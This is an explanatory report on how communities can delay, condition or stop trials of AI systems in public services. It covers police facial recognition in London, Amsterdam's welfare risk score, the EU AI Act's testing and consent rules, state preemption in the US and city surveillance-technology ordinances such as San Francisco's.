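# Local rights to object to AI trials in public services

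## What is an AI pilot, and what is a right to object to one?

A local right to object is a formal power that lets a community, or the people who represent it, delay, stop or attach conditions to the trial of an AI system in a public service. Police forces, welfare offices, schools and transport authorities regularly run such trials, using a system on real people in one place for a few months before deciding whether to adopt it more widely. The people affected rarely get to choose individually whether to take part, but some laws give them a collective choice. Surveillance-technology ordinances in a number of US cities require departments to report on a surveillance tool and usually to get the elected council's approval before using it. In Britain, a driverless taxi service needs local consent. Elsewhere, residents may get a public meeting or only a posted sign.

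### Between the laboratory and full adoption

A pilot, or trial, is the use of a system on real people for a limited time or in a limited area, before a decision on full adoption. The Australian Government's *AI transition stages and dimensions*, a guide for its own agencies, places the pilot between a proof of concept and production. In a proof of concept, a small team checks whether an idea can work, often with synthetic data, and the agency expects some failures. In a pilot, real staff or citizens encounter the system, the data are live or nearly so, and failure "is still possible but must be controlled". In production, the system reaches everyone and failures must be rare. People in a pilot therefore bear a risk of failure that the agency would not accept for the whole population.

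Officials sometimes use "pilot" in a narrower sense. The UK Cabinet Office advises in *Testing and piloting services* (2021) that a pilot is usually the last test before full rollout and serves to fix operational problems. Under this guidance, a pilot should not test whether the policy is appropriate or compare it with alternatives, and full implementation is normally meant to follow directly. Residents who expect a pilot to settle whether a system belongs in a public service may find that the agency decided this before the pilot began.

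Live facial recognition in policing is a well-documented case. Software measures each face that passes a camera and compares it with a watchlist of people whom the police or the courts want to find. If two faces are similar enough, nearby officers get an alert, look at both images and decide whether to approach the person. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a guide from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, reports that scientists at the National Physical Laboratory found an 89% chance that the algorithm would recognise someone on the watchlist. With a list of 10,000 images, the chance that it would wrongly flag a person who was not on the list was at worst 1 in 6,000.

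British Transport Police, which polices the railways, began a six-month pilot of the same algorithm in London stations on 11 February 2026. By September the force had spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from the technology, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026). At the laboratory's worst false-match rate, 500,000 faces would have produced about 83 false matches, though shorter watchlists could account for some of the difference. The pilot also tested whether scanning a station concourse leads to arrests, which a laboratory could not do, and that result was poor. Full adoption goes beyond a pilot. In March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used live facial recognition, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, and the government planned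 to extend it to all of them.

A licence-plate reader photographs each passing vehicle, and its software reads the plate and stores it with the time and place. Police can get an alert when a plate on a "hot list" goes by, or search old records to see where a car has been. Every US police department that serves more than a million residents reported using the technology, compared with nearly 22% of all departments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate Readers* (2026). How long the data are kept depends on the agency's storage rules, so records can remain long after a trial ends.

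A benefit-fraud risk score is a software estimate, based on past cases, of how likely a welfare application is to need investigation. Amsterdam's version, Smart Check, used 15 data points, including the applicant's housing situation, income, assets and earlier benefits. After three years of development, the city ran new applications through the software in the spring and summer of 2023. Those labelled "worth investigating" went to enforcement staff, so an error could subject a real applicant to an intrusive inquiry. The city never adopted Smart Check as its permanent way of handling claims. *Researchworthiness*, the system's official entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, lists it as out of use.

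A school district might want software that marks essays. Staff first run it on old essays with the names removed and compare its marks with the teachers' marks, which affects no pupil. In the pilot, two schools use it for a term, and pupils receive its marks. If the district then adopts the software, every school uses it every year.

A driverless taxi carries paying passengers without a human driver. Cameras and other sensors track the road, and software steers, brakes and picks the route. The developer first tests the software in simulation and on closed tracks. In a pilot, a limited fleet carries paying passengers in part of a city. Under full adoption, the operator runs an ordinary service wherever its licence allows. Everyone who drives, cycles or walks on the same streets also becomes part of the pilot, even if they never booked a ride.

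### Why individual consent falls short

Medical researchers commonly ask each person for consent before testing on them, and the European Union's AI Act takes the same approach to tests of AI in real-world conditions. Under Article 61 (2024, in Springlex's edition), those who run the test must as a general rule obtain freely given, informed consent from each subject beforehand, after explaining the test's purpose, conditions and expected duration. Individual consent suits a trial with volunteers but is very poorly suited to a trial on a street.

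British police must tell passers-by that a camera will scan their faces, but they do not ask permission. People can sometimes avoid the scan. British Transport Police, for example, provide other routes around the recognition zone, and they immediately delete the biometric data of anyone who does not trigger an alert. But avoiding the scan depends on seeing the sign in time, understanding it and having a few minutes to spare. Drivers have less choice about number-plate cameras, because the law requires them to display their plates. If police asked each person for consent, the people on the watchlist would be the most likely to decline, so the trial could not show whether the system finds them.

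Amsterdam put every benefit application through Smart Check, so claimants who depended on the benefit could refuse only by going without it. European privacy law recognises this problem in general terms. *Recital 43 Freely given consent*, on GDPR.eu, an explanatory note to the General Data Protection Regulation, describes it as "unlikely that consent was freely given" where a public authority wants to use a person's data. In the taxi trial, passengers consent by booking, but pedestrians at the crossing have not agreed to take part.

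The people affected do not seem to think that a right to complain afterwards makes up for this. A study by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and the Toulouse School of Economics found that people who depend on benefits are the most sceptical of automated welfare decisions, according to idw, a German science news service. A hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not change their basic rejection, according to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*. The study measured attitudes, so it does not show whether appeals correct errors.

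Agencies more often answer such worries by keeping a human in the process. An officer compares the images before stopping anyone, and in Amsterdam several employees in turn handled a flagged file before one of them made the decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies that call for such checks and concluded that people cannot reliably carry them out. Green proposed that an agency justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence, and not use it until the public has reviewed and approved the justification. His proposal concerns adoption and is awkward to apply to pilots, because some of the evidence he asks for, such as whether staff catch the system's errors in daily work, may be hard to get without a pilot.

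### The scale of powers

If individuals cannot decide, a community may do so on their behalf, with more or less force. From weakest to strongest, its powers are:

- Notice: the operator must tell people that the trial is taking place, and where. British police must do this for live facial recognition unless there is a critical and urgent threat. Nobody gains the power to change anything.
- Consultation: the deciding body must ask for views, which it may then overrule.
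- Advisory opinion: a standing body examines the plan and issues a formal recommendation. The deciding body may still go ahead, but it does so against advice on the record.
- Conditional approval: the community's representatives give permission that lapses, or that they can withdraw, if the operator does not meet stated terms. A council might allow thirty cameras for three months and end the permission if the police share the data with another agency.
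- Veto: a power to refuse that the operator cannot overrule.

A right to object lets its holder delay a pilot, set conditions on it or stop it. Notice alone is not enough, though people cannot object to a trial they have not heard of. Consultation and advisory opinions qualify only if the trial cannot proceed until they are complete.

Something close to consultation took place in the west of England in 2026. The office of the police and crime commissioner, the elected official who oversees the local force, led discussions with residents, academics and community representatives to inform the "scrutiny and oversight arrangements" for live facial recognition. Avon and Somerset Police (2026) then announced a first deployment in Bath for 25 November. On this account, residents could influence oversight of the technology, but the police decided whether to use it.

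A stronger formal power does not always have more effect. Amsterdam's participation council, a panel of up to 15 citizens and interest-group representatives, could only advise. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop Smart Check. The pilot went ahead, but the developers first removed variables that might lead to discrimination, according to openresearch.amsterdam, a research site. In Los Angeles, the elected council had the power to send a licence-plate-reader pilot back to the board that had approved it. In October 2026 it voted 9 to 6 to do so but needed ten votes, so the pilot could proceed (Rainey, 2026, *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*).

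### When the powers apply, and who holds them

A community can use these powers before the agency buys the system, while it is running, or when the agency wants to renew or extend the trial. Objectors have the most leverage before purchase, because nobody has yet spent money or trained staff, but they also have the least evidence. At renewal the evidence may exist, but the agency has equipment and habits built around the system, and often plans to continue.

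A power that applies only to spending may not cover a free trial. The Los Angeles police wanted to put 30 cameras on streetlights for three months under a contract with the manufacturer, Axon Enterprise, at no cost to the city, according to MyNewsLA's *Council Committee Recommends Against Proposed ALPR Streetlight Pilot Program* (2026). Such a trial can still create demand for a later purchase.

Pilots also change while they run. The six-month London stations pilot was due to end on 11 August 2026. The day before, British Transport Police announced in *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations* that the trial would continue until November and expand to Victoria Underground station the next day. The Mayor's Office and Transport for London had worked with the force on the change, so elected government had some part in it. But a community that had a say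 only before February would have considered a six-month trial at railway stations, not the nine-month trial that included the Underground.

Several kinds of body can hold a right to object. An elected council answers to all voters, most of whom may never encounter the system. An appointed board, such as the Los Angeles Board of Police Commissioners, has more time for detail but does not answer to voters. A body of service users, such as Amsterdam's participation council, has direct experience of the service, but it usually has the weakest powers and may not last. Amsterdam discontinued its council as of 2024. Voters can also decide directly in a referendum. The choice matters because the people a trial affects most may be a small minority of residents, as benefit claimants are in most cities, and the majority can approve a trial that poses little risk to itself.

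### Two claims about what the powers do

Arguments over these rights mostly concern two claims about their effects. One is that a right to object increases what people learn about safety from pilots. Safety learning means reliable new knowledge, available to others, of how often and for whom a system fails. Agencies do not always share this knowledge unprompted. The Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition cameras on lampposts in Croydon, south London. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reported 173 arrests over 24 operations. The force also reported a single false alert, but it had not released the full evaluation, according to *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, an article by the civil liberties organisation Statewatch. A council with the power to refuse the trial could have made publishing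 the evaluation a condition of approval.

The same power could also distort what officials learn from a trial, if only willing places host one. Site-selection bias is the error that arises when the places that host a trial differ from the places where officials apply its result. Place can matter a great deal. More than 470,000 people passed the Croydon cameras, according to police figures in SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The stations pilot scanned a similar number of faces, and no arrests came directly from the technology. The forces may have used different watchlists and counted arrests differently, but someone who had seen only one pilot would have formed a very different view of the system from someone who had seen only the other.

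The other claim is that a right to object only causes displacement, meaning that a refused trial moves to another place, agency, operator or legal form. A company that one city turns away may go to the next, or a police force may get the same data from a private camera network. If this happens often, the right protects communities organised enough to use it and passes the risk to those that are not. Testing this claim requires evidence of where each refused system went next, not just a count of refusals.

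## Which laws give communities a say over AI trials, and which take it away?

The European Union, Britain and the United States have no general law that lets a community stop a trial of an AI system in a public service. Existing binding powers, such as the US surveillance ordinances and Britain's consent rule for driverless taxis, are narrow. EU law mostly protects people as individuals and relies on a regulator to check trial plans.

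| Place and type of trial | Whom the operator must ask | Does the answer bind? |
|---|---|---|
| EU: test of a high-risk AI system before its release (AI Act, Articles 60 and 61) | Each person in the test, and a national regulator | Yes. A person can stay out, and the regulator can refuse the whole test |
| EU: the same test by police, where asking people would prevent it | The regulator | Yes |
| EU: a public body's first use of a high-risk system (AI Act, Article 27, from December 2027) | Nobody, though it must notify the regulator | No |
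| EU and UK: data processing that poses a high risk to people (GDPR, Article 35(9)) | The people affected or their representatives, "where appropriate" | No |
| England: live facial recognition by police | No outside body | No |
| Britain: driverless taxis | The local licensing authority | Yes |
| US cities with a surveillance-technology ordinance | The elected council, in most versions | Yes |
| Other US cities | The council, if the trial needs its money or its approval of a contract | Yes, for the money or the contract |
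| San Francisco: new police surveillance tools since March 2024 | The elected Board of Supervisors, up to a year after use begins | Yes, but only once the tool is in use |

### Testing under the EU's AI Act

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts most research and testing before a product's release, but not testing in real-world conditions, according to the text archived by ETO, a technology-policy research project at Georgetown University. Article 60 sets the terms for real-world tests of "high-risk" systems outside a regulatory sandbox, a testing scheme that a regulator supervises. The Act's high-risk uses include software that helps decide who gets welfare benefits, marks students' work, identifies people by their faces or supports certain police decisions.

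The developer must send a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator for AI products. If the regulator does not answer within 30 days, the test counts as approved unless national law rules out approval by silence, according to RGPD's *Testing of high-risk AI systems in real world conditions*, an online edition of the article. The test may last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by another six after notifying the regulator and explaining why. During the test, the regulator can make unannounced inspections, and staff must be able to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations. The developer must report any serious incident and either limit the harm immediately or suspend the test.

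When a test ends, the developer tells the regulator the outcome, but Article 60 does not require it to tell the people who live where the test took place. The Act also keeps the register entries for these tests private unless the developer agrees to make them public, so residents might never learn that a test happened in their area.

Participants must know about the trial, because Article 61 requires their consent. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* reproduces the list of what the developer must explain, including the right to refuse and the right to withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. A benefit claimant could therefore keep her own file out of a fraud-detection test, but neither she, the city council nor a panel of claimants could stop the test, because the Act gives them no part in the decision.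 Individual refusals could block it only if so many claimants refused that the developer ran out of people to test.

### The exception for police

The Council of the European Union (2023), which represents the member governments, recorded the concern that police might be unable to get consent before a test. The final text lets police test without consent where asking for it would prevent the system from being tested. In those cases, the test and its outcome must not have any negative effect on the people tested, and the police must delete those people's data afterwards.

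Read strictly, this allows much less than British police have done. A force could run face-matching software silently and count its matches, but it could hardly arrest someone because of an alert. The Croydon trial, which led to arrests, would not have met the condition. The Act also restricts live facial recognition by police in public places to a few serious purposes, and Article 60 does not relax that restriction. An EU police test under the exception could show how often the software errs, but little about how officers act on its alerts.

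Any agency has a simpler way to avoid seeking consent. Article 60 covers tests that take place before a system goes on the market or into service. If a welfare office buys a finished product and tries it on one district's claimants for six months, it has probably put the product into service. The Act's consent rule would then not apply, even if the office called the trial a pilot.

### Impact assessments and the 2026 delay

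In such a case, Article 27 requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. According to RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, the assessment must describe how and how often the body will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm it could do them, how staff will oversee it and what will happen if the harm occurs. The body then sends the results to the regulator, but it does not have to consult the groups it has identified. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the developer, so a second city might start a trial using an assessment written about the first.

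The Act's preamble says public bodies "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate (European Commission, *Recital 96*). A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty of its own, and "could" would be weak wording even in an article. Article 27 also exempts systems used in critical infrastructure, which includes road traffic management.

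None of this applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The assessment duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses. The delay covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, and the testing rules are in Chapter VI, so the consent requirement keeps its original start date of 2 August 2026. The same date appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions*.

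An agency that joins a formal test of an unreleased system today must make sure the developer has each person's consent. Under the Act, an agency that skips the test and puts the system straight into service needs no consent, and no rights assessment until December 2027. If it starts before then, the high-risk rules will apply to the system only once its design changes significantly, or by 2 August 2030 at the latest if the system is intended for public authorities. Delaying the high-risk rules was meant to ease a heavier-than-expected compliance burden, but for now it also makes the less cautious route easier.

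The same regulation added Article 60a, which could weaken local control. It lets member states set up frameworks for testing AI in a further group of products, including motor vehicles. A state that does so must ensure that the public authorities responsible for infrastructure "remove any practical obstacles", including procedural rules on access, where the tests require this. A city that runs its own streets may therefore have to accommodate a test it would rather refuse, depending largely on how its state writes the framework.

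### The data-protection duty to ask

Of the EU rules on AI in public services, the General Data Protection Regulation comes closest to requiring consultation. An organisation that plans to process personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk must first carry out a data protection impact assessment. Under Article 35(9), it must also seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate". Britain's version of the regulation has the same wording.

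This duty to seek people's views has applied since 2018 and covers pilots as well as full adoption. It is easy to avoid because the organisation itself judges whether asking is appropriate, and it may hold back to protect commercial or public interests or the security of the processing. Even when it asks, it does not have to follow the views it receives. Police work is mostly outside the duty because separate data-protection rules govern law enforcement in both the EU and Britain. Those rules require an impact assessment but do not require police to seek anyone's views.

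### England: the police decide

No specific legislation authorises live facial recognition in England and Wales, according to a report by the London Assembly member Zoë Garbett (London Assembly, *Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause*). Police forces rely on their general common law powers, within the limits of data protection, human rights and equality law, according to *Home Office launches consultation on legal framework* by techUK, the technology industry's trade association. Each force therefore decides whether and where to use the cameras.

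The Metropolitan Police tried live facial recognition outside the Westfield shopping centre in Newham, east London, in 2018. In January 2023 the borough's council voted unanimously for a motion to suspend its use in Newham until biometric regulations and safeguards against discrimination were in place. Areeq Chowdhury, the councillor who proposed the motion, called the technology "fingerprinting without consent". According to Computer Weekly's *Newham Council rejects use of live facial-recognition tech by police*, the council had no power to halt deployments, so the motion instructed the council's chief executive to write to the Home Office, the mayor of London and the police.

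The police and the Home Office indicated they would not suspend the cameras. The Home Office said they helped tackle knife crime, rape, child sexual exploitation and terrorism, but the Metropolitan Police confirmed that the technology had led to no arrests for those offences. Between January and July 2022 the force had scanned about 144,000 faces and made eight arrests. The councillors' doubts about the cameras' usefulness were reasonable on those figures, but would be harder to justify after Croydon, where the arrests included people wanted for rape and kidnap.

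Before any deployment, the local command unit carries out a community impact assessment, which a police spokesperson said involves "speaking to a wide number of local groups". But the police choose the groups, weigh the answers and make the decision, and a unanimous vote of the elected council did not change that decision. In August 2024 the council said the police had ignored its concerns and were going ahead, according to Newham Voices' *Police ignore Council call not to use facial recognition technology* (2024). In *Statement on the use of facial recognition technology in Newham*, Virdee, the cabinet member for community safety, could only urge the police to reconsider.

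Islington became the third London borough to call for a stop to live facial recognition, after Haringey and Newham, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch's *Islington Council vote to ban live facial recognition*. The police used the cameras in Northumberland Park, in Haringey, in 2024, according to Garbett's research. The London Assembly, which scrutinises the mayor, voted 14 to 3 to back continued use and to ask the mayor and the police commissioner to write to every borough, reassuring them and asking whether they supported deployment in their areas, according to its *Live facial recognition*. The motion made no provision for boroughs that answered no.

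### The government's plans for a new law

In November 2026 the government set out plans for a law on police use of facial recognition. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) proposes specific powers and obligations for the police and other public bodies that use the technology, and an independent oversight body. The police would have to show that a deployment was intelligence-led and proportionate, and independent testers would have to check the software for bias by age, sex and race. If a force broke the rules, the oversight body could in extreme cases seek a court injunction to stop it using the technology, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

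The watchdog would be the first body set up with the power to go to court over a police force's use of facial recognition cameras. Newham could presumably complain to it, but its job would be to enforce national rules. The Home Office's announcement gives councils no power to approve or refuse a deployment, so a force that complied with the rules could go ahead in a borough that had voted against it. The Local Government Association, which speaks for councils, supported a single legal framework but warned that local accountability was at risk without clearer national rules, according to Local Government Lawyer's *LGA calls for consolidated legal safeguards for police use of facial recognition*.

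Before making these plans, the government ran a public consultation from December 2025 to February 2026 and drew on a survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales. A sample of that size can measure national opinion, but it includes only a handful of people from any one borough. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plans in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but asked who would judge whether a particular use was acceptable. The bill had not yet reached Parliament when he wrote. Meanwhile, the Metropolitan Police were preparing to bring facial recognition cameras to the West End and Soho, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026).

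Elected officials in London have more control when the police want to spend money. The mayor's policing office blocked a £50 million contract between the Metropolitan Police and Palantir, a US data analytics company. Palantir claimed in court that this was unlawful and later settled the case, according to Law360's *Palantir Ends London Mayor Row Over Blocked £50M Deal*. The power belongs to the mayor and covers the whole city, so it would not have helped Newham.

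### Budgets and contracts in US cities

US city councils also ordinarily control spending. In most cities the police are a department of the city government, and the council passes the annual budget and votes on contracts above a certain value. A council that dislikes an AI system can refuse to pay for it, which gives it a limited veto without any special law on AI or surveillance.

Trials often fall below the value at which a contract needs a vote, and some, like the trial of Axon cameras in Los Angeles, are free. Police can also get equipment through grants or donations, and cities differ on whether the council must vote to accept them. Most surveillance-technology ordinances fill part of this gap by requiring the council to approve the use of a tool even if it is free.

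Other agencies are outside the city council's control from the start. Voters in most counties elect a sheriff, who runs the department independently, though the county board sets its budget. School districts usually have their own elected boards, and many transport authorities answer to boards whose members several governments appoint. State police and federal agencies can work in a city without asking its council. A resident who objects to a licence-plate reader may first have to find out which of these bodies installed it.

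### How states override cities

Preemption happens when a higher government's law removes a lower government's power to regulate something. The higher law may state this outright, or a court may infer it because the local rule conflicts with the higher law or enters a field that the higher government has reserved for itself. US cities are especially vulnerable to preemption because they get their powers from their state. Some state constitutions protect some local self-government, known as home rule, but a legislature can usually override a city ordinance with an ordinary statute.

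How much control a city loses to a state AI law depends on the law's wording. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, supersedes any local ordinance, resolution, rule or other regulation on the use of AI systems. Taken literally, that would include a city's requirement that its police get council approval before using AI software. A Texas council could probably still vote against buying a particular product, since a single purchasing decision is hardly a regulation. California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models overrides only local rules on how developers manage catastrophic risks, so it does not affect Californian cities' surveillance ordinances. Both states largely reserve the regulation of driverless cars to themselves.

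### The federal attempts

Congress can override both state and local laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium that would have barred any state "or political subdivision" from enforcing laws that limited or regulated AI systems in interstate commerce. It had no exemption for a government's rules about its own use of AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium. Supporters then tried to attach a similar provision to the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out that December.

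President Trump signed an executive order on the subject the same month. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so the order instead set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. It also called for a bill that would replace conflicting state laws with a national standard but leave several subjects alone, including state governments' procurement and use of AI.

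Whether a city's rules for its own services would survive therefore would depend on which text Congress passed. A law with the order's exemption would probably spare them. The order refers to state government, not cities, but cities are legally subdivisions of their states and would have a good argument that the exemption covers them too. The House's moratorium would have put them at serious risk. For example, a requirement for council approval of facial recognition would have been a local law restricting an AI system, though the same ordinance's rules on ordinary cameras would have stood.

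Cities would still have had arguments in court. In *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a federal telecommunications law did not prevent Missouri from barring its own cities from the telephone business, because Congress must be unmistakably clear when it wants to come between a state and its local governments. In the *Boston Harbor* case (1993), the Court held that a state agency acting as a buyer, much as a private company would, was not regulating for the purposes of federal labour law. A city could argue that it, too, is acting as a buyer when it chooses police software. Neither case was about AI, though, and an ordinance that binds every department for years looks more like regulation than a single purchase does. The buyer argument would therefore be stronger for a council that refused one pilot than for a city with a permanent approval procedure.

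### San Francisco's Proposition E

Voters can also take power away from their own council. San Francisco's 2019 surveillance-technology ordinance required city departments to get the Board of Supervisors, the elected council, to approve a use policy before they acquired or used a new surveillance tool. In March 2024, voters approved Proposition E, which Mayor London Breed had put on the ballot. It lets the police use a new tool for up to a year without an approved policy, and keep using it after that while approval is pending.

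Suppose the police start flying new camera drones on 1 January. Under the 2019 rule, the flights would have had to wait for a written policy, public hearings and a vote. Under Proposition E, the department has until the end of December to submit the policy, and the drones keep flying even if the supervisors then spend eight months on it. A six-month pilot could begin, end and lead to a decision to adopt the drones before the supervisors had received a policy to vote on.

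There is a reasonable case for holding the vote after a year of use. The supervisors can draw on local experience instead of only the department's forecast, and police can respond quickly to a new kind of crime. But the proposition lets the police decide what they record during that year, and the people they film have no say in the terms until it is over. Civil liberties groups campaigned against the measure.

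It also changed what happens when the supervisors do nothing. Before, the police could not use a tool until a majority of the board approved it. Now they can keep using a tool they have already started using unless a majority votes to stop it.

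## How does a surveillance-technology ordinance work?

Santa Clara County, which covers much of Silicon Valley, passed a surveillance-technology ordinance in June 2016, before San Francisco passed its own in 2019. Later in 2016, civil liberties groups launched a national campaign for such laws, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) publishes a model bill that councils can adapt. By February 2020, 15 places had such an ordinance, according to *New CCOPS on the Beat*, a report by the New York privacy group S.T.O.P. *Using Community Control and Oversight Laws to Resist and Abolish Police Surveillance*, by the legal scholar Vincent Southerland, later put the number at more than 20. Because councils adapt the bill, residents' powers over a trial may differ considerably between cities with such ordinances.

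### The model bill

The ACLU's *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024) covers any electronic device or software capable of collecting, analysing or sharing information that could be linked to a particular person or group. Its examples include licence-plate readers, face-recognition databases, gunshot detectors and predictive policing software. Under this definition, a camera the city buys to count traffic is a surveillance technology if it could also identify the cars. San Francisco's definition is narrower because it depends on what a tool is used, designed or mainly intended to do.

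A department needs the council's approval before it buys or borrows a surveillance tool, accepts one as a gift, applies for a grant for one, or uses one it already has for a new purpose. A new version needs approval if its capabilities differ significantly from the old one's. A software update that let officers search old footage for a man in a red jacket would probably need a vote, even if the cameras stayed the same.

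To get approval, the department writes two documents. The impact report explains how the tool works, what it is for, what it costs, how the department will choose locations, and how it might harm civil rights. The use policy sets binding rules on permitted and prohibited uses, data storage, sharing with other agencies, audits and complaints. It must also explain why the department will keep data no longer than "absolutely necessary". Both documents must be on the city's website for at least 21 days before the council holds a public hearing, where residents can testify in person, in writing or online.

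The council may approve the tool only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that the proposal will safeguard civil rights and liberties. It must also find that the use will not discriminate, target people for their opinions or have a disparate impact on any community. A disparate impact is an adverse effect that falls disproportionately on people with a legally protected characteristic, such as race or religion, whether or not anyone intended it. A strict reading of this test could rule out cameras placed according to crime statistics in a racially segregated city. But the council makes the finding itself, and the bill does not specify how much evidence the council needs.

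For a trial, the council has to weigh benefits against costs before anyone has used the tool locally. San Francisco's ordinance helps a little by requiring the impact report to summarise other governments' experience with the tool, including failures and unexpected costs, though the first city to try a tool has no such experience to draw on.

Within 12 months of approval, and every year after that, the department must report how and where it used the tool, what it cost, with whom it shared data, and what complaints, rule violations and unequal effects it found. It must then hold a public meeting, and the council must apply the approval test again. If the tool no longer passes, the council must end its use or change the policy to fix the problem.

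This schedule suits permanent tools better than trials, because a two-month pilot would end long before the first report was due. The bill also does not require the report to include how often the tool was wrong, so a council would have to demand that separately.

The bill also requires departments to seek approval for existing tools within 120 days of the law taking effect, and to stop using any that the council has not approved within 180 days of receiving the documents. San Francisco instead lets departments keep using existing tools until the Board of Supervisors acts. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), an audit by the San Francisco Controller's Office, found that 31 tools that predated the ordinance still had no approved policy in October 2025.

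Under the model bill, any violation counts as an injury, so anyone can sue without showing that the tool recorded them. A court can order the department to stop and can exclude illegally gathered evidence. The city pays the legal costs of plaintiffs who win. Knowing violations are also a crime, with a fine of up to $2,500 for each use. The NACDL, the national association of criminal defence lawyers, found only three places with a rule excluding such evidence. In San Francisco, only people affected by a violation can sue, and they must first give the city written notice and 30 days to correct the problem, which is half the length of a 60-day trial.

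### A free trial in San Francisco

Suppose a vendor offers the San Francisco police 30 AI cameras, free for 60 days, with software that detects people and vehicles and lets officers search for them by description. The city's ordinance (City and County of San Francisco, 2019), since amended several times, applies to borrowed tools and those acquired "without the exchange of monies", with no exemption for short trials. This wording closes off a common way for police to bypass elected officials. According to Restore the Fourth's *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances*, some charities buy equipment and lend it to the police, and some wealthy donors pay for it directly.

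Since Proposition E, the police can start first, but most other city departments must follow the full procedure:

1. The department writes the impact report and the use policy. Until the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Amendments* (2024), the city's Committee on Information Technology wrote the policy. Now the department that wants the tool drafts its own rules.
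2. The committee holds a public hearing and recommends that the supervisors adopt, change or reject the policy. Its privacy advisory board, whose members are city employees, reviews the documents.
3. The department posts both documents on its website at least 30 days before the first public meeting at which the supervisors consider them.
4. A committee of supervisors reviews the proposal. The full Board votes on it twice, and the mayor then signs or vetoes it.
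5. The approval takes effect 30 days after the mayor signs. The trial can then begin.
6. The department reports to the supervisors within 12 months, and every two years after that.

The wait would be longer than the trial. The 2024 amendments went from committee to the final vote in 22 days. At that pace, posting, voting and the final 30 days would take about 12 weeks, even if the mayor signed immediately. The information technology committee's review can add months. When the police proposed a policy for location trackers, 12 weeks passed between the advisory board's first hearing and the committee's recommendation.

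The police were allowed to pilot the trackers before the supervisors voted on them. The pilot began in October 2024, using devices that officers fire at a fleeing car so they can follow it by GPS. The supervisors approved the policy by 9 votes to 1 in April 2026, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Police Surveillance Technology Policy for Electronic Location Tracking Devices* (2026). The policy gives the required findings on benefits, rights and disparate impact in a single sentence and refers readers to the impact report for details.

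If the 30 cameras were openly mounted above public streets, the police would not need a vote even after a year. The San Francisco Police Department's *Public Safety Camera Ordinance* leaves the decision to install them to the police chief, after a community meeting. The surveillance ordinance would still bar the police and other city departments from using software to match faces, with a few exceptions.

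For departments that need approval, the vote covers only the uses and places named in the policy. Moving to a location the policy does not mention requires another vote. Under such a rule, British Transport Police could not have extended its stations pilot to the Underground with one day's notice.

San Francisco has also weakened the checks that follow approval. Under the 2024 amendments, the reports no longer have to state a tool's annual cost or the sharing of its data with outside bodies, though the model bill requires both. In July 2026 the supervisors voted 7 to 4 to have the city audit its use of surveillance technology every five years instead of every year. The change was part of a 362-page ordinance that began when the city attorney's staff and a Stanford University lab used AI to find redundant rules, according to Mission Local (2026). Several supervisors and the Board's clerk complained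 that they could not make sense of all the changes.

### How other cities do it

Oakland sends each proposal first to its Privacy Advisory Commission, a panel of nine volunteers appointed by the mayor and council members. The commission advises the council to approve, change or reject the proposal, but the council can overrule this advice. If the commission does not respond within 90 days, the department can go straight to the council. The volunteers do not work for the departments they review, unlike the city employees on San Francisco's advisory board. The digital rights group EFF, which compared the first 18 of these laws, recommends that councils have a reviewing body with expertise in surveillance technology. Southerland found independent community bodies in only a handful of places.

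San Diego created a similar Privacy Advisory Board in 2022, with seats reserved for experts in fields including law, auditing and computer security. The city council makes the final decision, and in November 2026 it scrapped surveillance cameras (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams*).

New York City's law gives the city council no vote. Under the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act of 2020, the police must publish a draft impact and use policy at least 90 days before using a new tool, and accept public comments for 45 days. They must consider the comments but do not have to follow them, so the only certain effect of the consultation is a three-month delay. In 2025 the council passed further bills, including one that lets the city's Department of Investigation request a list of the surveillance tools in use, according to Stateside Associates' *The Regulatory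 Shift in Municipal Surveillance*. That bill does not give the council a veto either.

San José matches the amount of review to the risk. Its Digital Privacy Office asks whether the tool would help people or punish them, whether the data are anonymous or sensitive, and whether people would know about the collection and consent to it. The answers determine the procedure, as the San Francisco Controller's Office describes it:

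| Risk | What the department must do | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Complete the privacy office's risk assessment | The privacy office |
| Medium | Write a use plan and publish it for comment | The privacy office |
| High | Also meet residents in person and publish a privacy review | The privacy office, after review by the city manager's office and the city council |

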